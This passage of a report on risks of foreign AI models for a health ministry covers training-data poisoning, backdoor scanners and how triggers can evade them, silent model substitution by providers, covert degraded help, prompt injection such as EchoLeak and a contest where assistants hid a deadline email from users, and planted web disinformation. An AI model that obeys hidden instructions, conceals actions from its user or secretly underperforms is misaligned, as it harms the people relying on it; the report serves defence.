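The size of the loss is harder to measure, because the usual score may not reflect what matters to the ministry. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which tests masking tools on Malaysian data, measures usefulness with BLEU, a score for how closely the wording matches the original. A file in which the software changed only the date of infection would score very well but be worthless for tracing an outbreak. The ministry should instead use a model on its own machines to summarize masked and unmasked versions of old case files, and have its epidemiologists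 compare the summaries.

The best anonymisers are large models, and *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) points out that a customer who uses a remote one has to send it the original text. A ministry that anonymises its files with a foreign AI service therefore discloses them to that service's provider, which is what anonymising them was meant to prevent.

Even if the ministry masked every name, the provider could still see that there was an outbreak. If the ministry also removed the symptoms, dates and places, the model would have nothing left to summarise.

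## Tampering with models and the software around them

The model may not work as its developer intended even if the provider cannot read the ministry's files and attestation succeeds. If an attacker altered the model before someone approved its fingerprint, the enclave runs the altered model and the fingerprint still matches.

### From training data to connectors

A developer first collects text, mostly from the public web, and trains a model to predict it. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The result is a large file of numerical parameters called weights. The provider of a hosted model keeps this file on its own servers, while the developer of an open-weight model uploads it to a model hub, a website where anyone can download it. In both cases,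 serving software loads the weights and handles requests, and connectors give the model access to the customer's databases, email or documents.

| Link | Who could tamper | What a customer of a hosted service could check | What a customer with open weights could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects; contractors who write examples | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the data |
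| Training | The developer's staff, or the host state through them | Behaviour on the customer's own test questions | The same, plus backdoor scanners |
| Weights and model hub | The developer, the hub, an intruder | A fingerprint, if the provider offers attestation | The file's fingerprint against the developer's; a malware scan |
| Serving software | The provider; maintainers of open-source packages; anyone who steals their passwords | A fingerprint, if the provider offers attestation | Fingerprints and signatures of every package |
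| Updates | The provider or the maintainers | Whether test results change | Everything above, before installing |
| Connectors | Their makers; the ministry's contractors | Fingerprints, signatures and permissions | The same |

An attacker near the start of the chain can affect more customers but has less control over the result. For example, someone who publishes poisoned web pages cannot know whether a developer will collect them or what a model will learn from them. Altering a connector affects only the customers who install it, but the attacker can take their data the same day.

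### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models therefore looked safe, because 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could write.

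Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, normally about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

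The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 already means visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the old 0.1% assumption, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length. One likely reason 250 were enough even for the largest model is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

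The backdoor was harmless, since a ministry would notice gibberish at once. The researchers chose it because they could measure it directly after pretraining. They also planted a harmful backdoor by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models learned to comply with dangerous requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the Llama model's clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. However, poisoning fine-tuning data is harder than putting up a web page, because the attacker has to get into material that the developer or its contractors prepare.

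The study's result refutes the argument that the sheer size of a training set protects a model, but it does not show that 250 web pages can plant a harmful backdoor in a frontier model. The largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages one kind of task, might need more poisoned documents. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

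### Finding a backdoor

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived the standard safety training meant to remove them. Detection has since improved, at least for small models.

The best-tested scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger is Microsoft's, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The model often writes out pieces of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur and adds each to ordinary questions. A real trigger makes the answers more predictable and very different from the usual ones, and it changes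 which words the model relates to each other internally.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. If a ministry put the chance of a fixed-sentence backdoor at 1% before the scan, a clean result would lower it to about 0.1%. That estimate only holds for backdoors like those in the test, where the models had at most 14 billion parameters and the triggers were mostly fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which the scanner would otherwise pick up.

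An attacker could use a context-dependent trigger to target government users. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that gave politically slanted answers only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The attacker would not have to type the trigger, because officials would supply it in their ordinary work.

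Their detector trains a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal computations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. This training doesn't include the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and chance gives about 0.02. The backdoor for federal employees scored 0.32. A planted phrase that switched off another model's safety training scored up to 0.80. An attacker who knew the method could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

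The method ranks prompts for any model, clean or not, so these scores are not error rates. A person has to read the top prompts and decide whether something is wrong. The method also needs test prompts similar to the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few groups of these by hand. A ministry would have to include prompts that resemble its own work.

Another approach finds the trigger in the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one and calculates how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary. Comparing the result with a few ordinary fine-tuned versions removes the changes that any fine-tuning would cause. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the attacker trained the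 model to keep this measurement low, the method failed completely and the backdoor still worked every time.

Khilar's method would suit a ministry whose contractor adapts an open-weight model, because the contractor's changes are the suspect part. The method cannot find a backdoor that the original developer planted, because it needs a clean original model to subtract.

Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, whoever sets the weights can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. For one class of networks, even unlimited computing power would not reveal it. The proofs cover simpler networks and image models, not today's language models, and they assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Khilar also cites another theorist, who argues that when an attacker can only poison the training data, an auditor can in principle reconstruct any trigger the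 model can learn from examples. A backdoor that a stranger plants through poisoned web pages is therefore probably easier to detect than one built in by a developer acting for its host state.

It may also be possible to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and recognise when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In tests on controlled models with backdoors the researchers knew about, the classifiers scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. The paper also reports that specialised retraining removed some backdoors that ordinary safety training had left in place, but concludes that no scanner of the Microsoft type can certify a large frontier model.

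None of these studies found a backdoor that a state had planted in a released model. Most did not test for one, because researchers had deliberately poisoned nearly all the suspect models. Haselhorst and colleagues examined two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and an early DeepSeek model, for censorship of sensitive political topics. Their detector ranked the relevant prompts for Qwen2.5 far above chance, with a score of 0.49. This shows the method can find hidden behaviour in a commercial model, but censorship is a known feature of Chinese models and not evidence of a secret trigger.

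The lack of a known case is only weak evidence of safety, since a competent state would first test its backdoor against the published scanners. The evidence is even weaker for proprietary models, because Microsoft's scanner does not work on them (The Hacker News, 2026). Outsiders can scan Qwen or DeepSeek, whose weights are public, but not Claude or GPT-6. Public research is therefore more likely to expose a backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model than in an American hosted one, regardless of which is more likely to have one.

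### Malicious files and packages

Microsoft (2026) warns that a model file can contain malware that runs when the model is loaded. An attacker who can run code on the ministry's computer this way does not need a subtle backdoor. Some older file formats allow this because they store instructions along with the numbers. Formats that store only numbers prevent it, and ordinary malware scanners can catch many of the malicious files in other formats. Guarding against this malware is much easier than finding hidden behaviour in the weights.

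In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main public hub for open-weight models, disclosed an intrusion into part of its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were involved. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. A ministry that had recorded the fingerprint of its model file could have confirmed that its own copy had not been altered.

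The clearest case of successful tampering in 2026 was the attack on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to many AI providers. LiteLLM often runs on machines that hold the passwords for all of them, which makes it an attractive target. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

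The attackers had probably obtained the publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code before each release. Datadog Security Labs describes this as part of a campaign in which the attackers used what they stole from one genuine project to compromise the next. Three days later, the campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services. Avoiding suspicious names would not have protected users, since these were the genuine packages.

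PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts the time at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI received the uploads and blocked them. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems. The number of victims is unknown, since one organisation's automated systems can download a package many times.

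FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, found that one version ran its malicious file automatically. The malware also had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without this bug, the attack would probably have lasted longer. Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed it at all, but that is too strong, because PyPI received 13 reports from worried users.

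A lock file is a simple defence that many customers did not use. It lists the exact version and fingerprint of every package, and the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations instead fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official ready-made image for running the gateway fixed its versions in a similar way and escaped the attack. PyPI also recommends a waiting period, for example three days, before installing any new release. This would have blocked the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and telnyx, which were online for less than four hours. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the ministry makes exceptions for them, and it only works if someone else installs the package first and notices the problem.

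A ministry may not know that it uses LiteLLM, because agent frameworks, connectors and contractors can install it as a component. Moia and colleagues likewise list compromised plugins among the ways to steal a company's secrets during development. The ministry should therefore ask every supplier for a full list of components. Choosing a domestic provider would not have helped if that provider had installed the same package on the same morning.

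In the ministry's attack tree, such a package is a cause under both the tampering branch, because it alters the software, and the data leakage branch, because it steals passwords that open stored files.

### Hosted models and silent substitution

The ministry never sees a hosted model's weights, so the provider can change them without the ministry knowing. The provider may do this to save money, for instance by switching to a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The host state could also order the provider to change the model for one customer.

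*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a dishonest provider and tried the available tests against it. Asking the model to identify itself was nearly useless, because it can rarely give its exact version and a hidden instruction can make it give a false identity. Classifiers that recognise a model by its writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but with quantized versions they did no better than chance at telling them from the originals. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on large models, but it failed when the provider substituted the quantized version in only a fifth of requests.

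Standard benchmarks are also a weak test of whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. On one benchmark, the original Llama-3-70B answered 78.17% of questions correctly and a quantized version answered 77.84%. An auditor would need roughly 250,000 questions for each version to detect such a small gap reliably. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

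The strongest software test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, because even small changes to the weights alter these probabilities. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which rules out proprietary models, and many providers withhold the probabilities. Anthropic, for example, provided none as of March 2025. Differences can also arise without tampering. When Cai and colleagues set several services and their own computers to choose the most probable token every time, the same open-weight models never produced exactly matching answers, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

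Researchers have since proposed more ways to detect altered or substituted models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a statistical test for quantization, removed safeguards, further training and complete replacement. Its developers tried the test on three major public services. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) checks for substitution using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display. It concludes that tests based only on answers or style offer limited protection against realistic substitution.

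Large substitutions are easier to catch, and some resellers appear to make them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official provider does not operate. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three closely. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed an identity test based on characteristic answers, although the test is probabilistic and a failure does not prove fraud. Google's official service for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the resellers' versions answered about 37% correctly.

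The findings do not extend to official providers or to authorised resellers such as Microsoft's Azure, which the researchers left out. Cai and colleagues only simulated dishonesty, so neither study shows an official provider secretly swapping its model. The results for unauthorised resellers matter most to a ministry that is in a country the official services exclude, or that buys through a local firm without asking where the answers come from.

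Such a ministry could protect itself from the worst cases by testing the model every month on fifty unpublished questions from its own work. If accuracy fell from 84% to 37%, the model would answer about 18 questions correctly instead of 42, which is far outside normal variation. The test would miss a quantized model, and it would also miss a backdoor unless one of the questions happened to contain the trigger.

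Cai and colleagues consider attestation from a hardware enclave the most robust check, if it covers the weights as well as the software. The ministry could then confirm that a proprietary model is the same one it tested last month. It still could not examine what the model had learned, and anyone able to forge the enclave's evidence could also forge this confirmation.

In its attack tree, the ministry assumes a 50% chance that it would miss tampering. That is reasonable for a crude substitution but too optimistic for a triggered backdoor in a hosted model. Raising the chance to 95% increases the annual probability of undetected tampering from 1.0% to 1.9%, and the total for all four harms from 16.0% to 16.8%. The increase is small only because the ministry puts the chance of tampering at 2% a year, an estimate with little support in the research.

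A hosted provider could give one ministry an altered model for an afternoon and then restore the original, leaving the ministry only the answers to examine. If the ministry downloads an open-weight model instead, the file stays the same until the ministry replaces it. Officials can rerun a suspicious prompt a year later, try new scanners as they appear, and compare the file's fingerprint with copies in other countries. A matching fingerprint rules out a special version for one customer, but not a backdoor that the developer gave to everyone.

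## Manipulated answers and instructions hidden in documents

A model whose fingerprint matches can still give the ministry manipulated answers. Its developer may have trained a political slant into it, or the provider may add instructions to every prompt. Outsiders can also manipulate answers without altering the model, by hiding instructions in a document it reads or publishing falsehoods online for it to find. Changing providers can help against a slanted model or a dishonest provider, but is much less useful against outsiders.

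### What providers put into answers

The quickest way to change a hosted model's answers is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before every user's message. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process on 14 May and instructed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The edit required no retraining and applied to everyone who asked Grok a question on X. xAI then began publishing Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

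Users noticed quickly because the edit was so clumsy. An instruction that only softened the advice about one treaty would have attracted much less attention.

A provider can also secretly change how its model responds to only certain kinds of work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. According to the text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users would not see these safeguards, which could alter the prompt or steer the model's internal computations. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman,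 2026) reported the company's retreat from the hidden safeguards a day after the release. Anthropic now visibly switches affected users to an older model.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers, and no government was involved. The episode is still the closest documented case of a provider secretly giving some customers worse answers. Critics learned of it from Anthropic's document. Nobody had detected it by testing the model, though they had hardly any time to try.

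Training can have subtler effects, which even the developer may not intend. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of whom the model was working for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, 30,250 requests in all, and had another language model grade the code for security flaws.

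Serious flaws appeared in 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote when given no description, and in 27.2% of those it wrote for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even after planning the code in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or filters, so these effects come from the model itself.

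The 27.2% figure is the largest effect that CrowdStrike reports. Each of the 121 settings produced only 250 answers, so the comparison is between 68 flawed programs and about 48. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3 of every 100 comparisons, and there were 120 settings to compare with the baseline. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several political terms, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the typical effect is probably smaller. The grader could also have introduced errors. It correctly identified flawed code in 91% of 85 answers that a person had also graded, but CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid the political words from the grader, which might have graded code for Tibet more strictly.

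CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code is a side effect of Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from alarming findings, but anyone can repeat the test because the model's weights are public. CrowdStrike published no separate figures for two of the settings it tested, a government organisation and a healthcare provider.

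In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured political slant more directly by comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

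CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The test also looked only for Chinese narratives, so it could not have revealed a similar slant towards Washington. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, also found that Chinese models tend to repeat Chinese narratives. They tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of Chinese official messaging. A ministry could therefore encounter this slant in a domestic product built on a Chinese open-weight model.

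The effect of the question's language is less clear. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from China's Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, found almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. One possible reason for the difference is that chatbots add their own filters, which CAISI usually avoids by running downloaded weights. Neither CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test of political narratives.

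### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. It works because the model receives the official's request and the attached files as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. For example, one of the forty case files might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to leave a certain clinic out of the summary.

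Hidden instructions can also make a model leak data. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and documents to answer questions. The attacker sends the employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks about a related subject, Copilot retrieves this email along with confidential files. The instructions make Copilot put some of the confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's software then sends that text to the attacker when it tries to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

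*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 American and Chinese models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model did something harmful and concealed it from the user. In one, a user asked an assistant for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

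Gemini is American, so a model's host state is a poor guide to this weakness. Attackers can also reuse successful attacks against other models. In tests, between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, depending on the model.

The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. A real attacker can compensate by sending many documents. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 with especially strong attacks, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the hundred would succeed 99%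 of the time. The measured 63% suggests that the model resists some attacks however often they are repeated.

The setting can matter even more. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment in early 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. The system card for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 reports the best result so far on the contest organiser's benchmark, and the card for Mythos 5.1 reports a further improvement over the company's earlier models.

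Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 cover a wider range of models. *INFUSE* (2026) tests agents on many kinds of task, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses attacks that quietly alter the user's task, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hides instructions in documents that a model uses to prepare compliance paperwork. Their methods differ too much for their results to be compared.

| Benchmark | Model and its developer's country | Successful attacks |
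|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (US) | 41.9% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5 (US) | 26.3% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5.4 (US) | 12.6% |
| *INFUSE* | Claude Haiku 4.5 (US) | 8.4% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | DeepSeek V3.1 (China) | 23.2% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | Kimi K2.5 (China) | 17.4% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Qwen2.5-7B (China) | 89.7% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Llama 3.1 8B (US) | 85.5% |
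| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Mistral-7B (France) | 83.8% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5 (US) | 10.7% |

A French ministry that ran Mistral-7B in its own building would be far more exposed to hidden instructions than one that sent its documents to Claude Sonnet 5 in the United States. This is probably because of Mistral-7B's size and age, since the small Chinese and American models did about as badly. Even a failed attack can do damage. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when someone had planted instructions.

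Chinese models varied in how well they resisted hijacking. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Ticong reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send away users' login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. By July 2026, none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 hijacked it. GLM-5.2 also withstood attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones, in a test that covered only one kind of attack. None of these results shows that a provider manipulated anyone, since any attacker, including China's adversaries, can exploit a model that is easy to hijack.

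Simple changes to the prompt help a little. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, repeating the user's task after the untrusted text reduced successful attacks from 23.2% to 16.6% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 17.4% to 10.3% for Kimi K2.5. Labelling the untrusted text made almost no difference. Restricting what the model can do is safer because it limits the damage from a successful attack. A summarising tool that cannot send emails or load outside images cannot leak files the way Copilot could. It can still leave a clinic out of the summary, so someone has to compare the summary with the files.

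In the ministry's attack tree, the chance that someone manipulates an important answer is 10% a year. That may be reasonable if all the files come from known hospitals, but it is too low if the model reads emails from strangers. Raising it to 50% increases the probability at the root from 16.0% to 22.9%. Whichever country the provider comes from, the tree also needs a new leaf under data leakage for attacks like EchoLeak.

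### Falsehoods planted on the web

An attacker who can't get a document into the ministry's files can publish falsehoods and wait for a model to pick them up. A Moscow-based network called Pravda does this on about 150 websites, which recycle material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles. Hardly anyone reads them, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

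In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false stories in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia.

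Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only the planted articles. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers even though they flagged the claims as disinformation. Their own study used only 13 questions, in English, on a single day in April 2025, and the chatbots have changed since.

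Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from how the two teams chose questions and counted answers. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user meets such a falsehood, because both teams asked about known false claims. Data voids explain why a false story reaches the user, but someone may still have planted it there. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create one artificially.

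A ministry is more likely than the general public to ask about poorly covered subjects. An outbreak in a border district might appear in only a few local news reports, in a language few people speak. A hostile state could easily publish more articles than that, so the English-language tests give little reassurance about such subjects. For work that needs only the case files, the ministry can switch off web search. This stops the model from finding new falsehoods but does not remove any it learned in training.

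### Telling targeting from bias and error

A slanted answer does not by itself show that someone targeted the ministry. *Hawkish AI?*, an evaluation by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to make hawkish, escalatory foreign policy recommendations. Diplomats who received such advice might suspect interference, even though the model would give other users much the same advice.

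Answers that change with the customer's identity would be stronger evidence. The ministry could send the same questions from its own account and from one that does not reveal who is asking, then have reviewers grade the answers without knowing which account they came from. It would need about 400 answers from each account to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as CrowdStrike's, 19% against 27%. It would also have to make sure both accounts used the same model, settings and instructions.

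Such a difference would still not prove intent. DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for certain groups, perhaps without anyone planning it. Errors that always favoured the host state in one negotiation would be more suspicious, especially if they appeared only during the talks. Proof would probably require evidence from inside the provider, such as the altered instruction, a government order or testimony from an employee. A test that found no difference would not rule out manipulation either, because an added instruction, like a swapped model, may be temporary.

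No publicly documented case exists of a provider or its host state altering answers for a particular foreign ministry. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies an earlier version of CrowdStrike's experiment as an AI incident, but the insecure code came from a laboratory test and no customer had received it. If a ministry were targeted, the case might never become public, because the altered answers would exist mainly in the records of the provider and the ministry, and a ministry that discovered them might prefer not to reveal its questions.

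## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

A ministry notices immediately when it loses access to its AI model, though it may never learn that someone altered an answer. With its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department became the first government body to use export controls to withdraw a running AI model. American companies had cut off foreign customers before, but under sanctions.

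### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The law firm HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, but Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model that month.

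The Commerce Department's letter arrived on Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. HSF Kramer puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, such as the Claude Opus series, stayed available throughout, and the order did not apply to other companies.

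| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce sends the first letter | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce sends a second letter with exemptions | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers | Selected US organisations |
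| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | US organisations first, with talks continuing about other partners |

The export controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the day after they ended, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Press reports rounded this period differently. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives roughly three. Anthropic gave no fixed date for customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but promised to restore their access as quickly as possible.

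Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses using the models in production lost access mid-task and usually had no contractual remedy, because the provider was obeying the law. But few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would do much more damage.

### The legal route

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The controls cover goods, software and "technology", which includes intangible information, and BIS can require a licence before a company exports any of these.

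BIS usually creates export licence requirements by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send an individual company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for particular exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The first letter to Anthropic was of this type. It required a licence rather than banning access, but Anthropic had no licence, so the immediate effect was the same.

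The order reached people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that gives a foreign person in California access to controlled technology is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States, such as a health ministry abroad. The rule does not cover Americans using the model in the United States.

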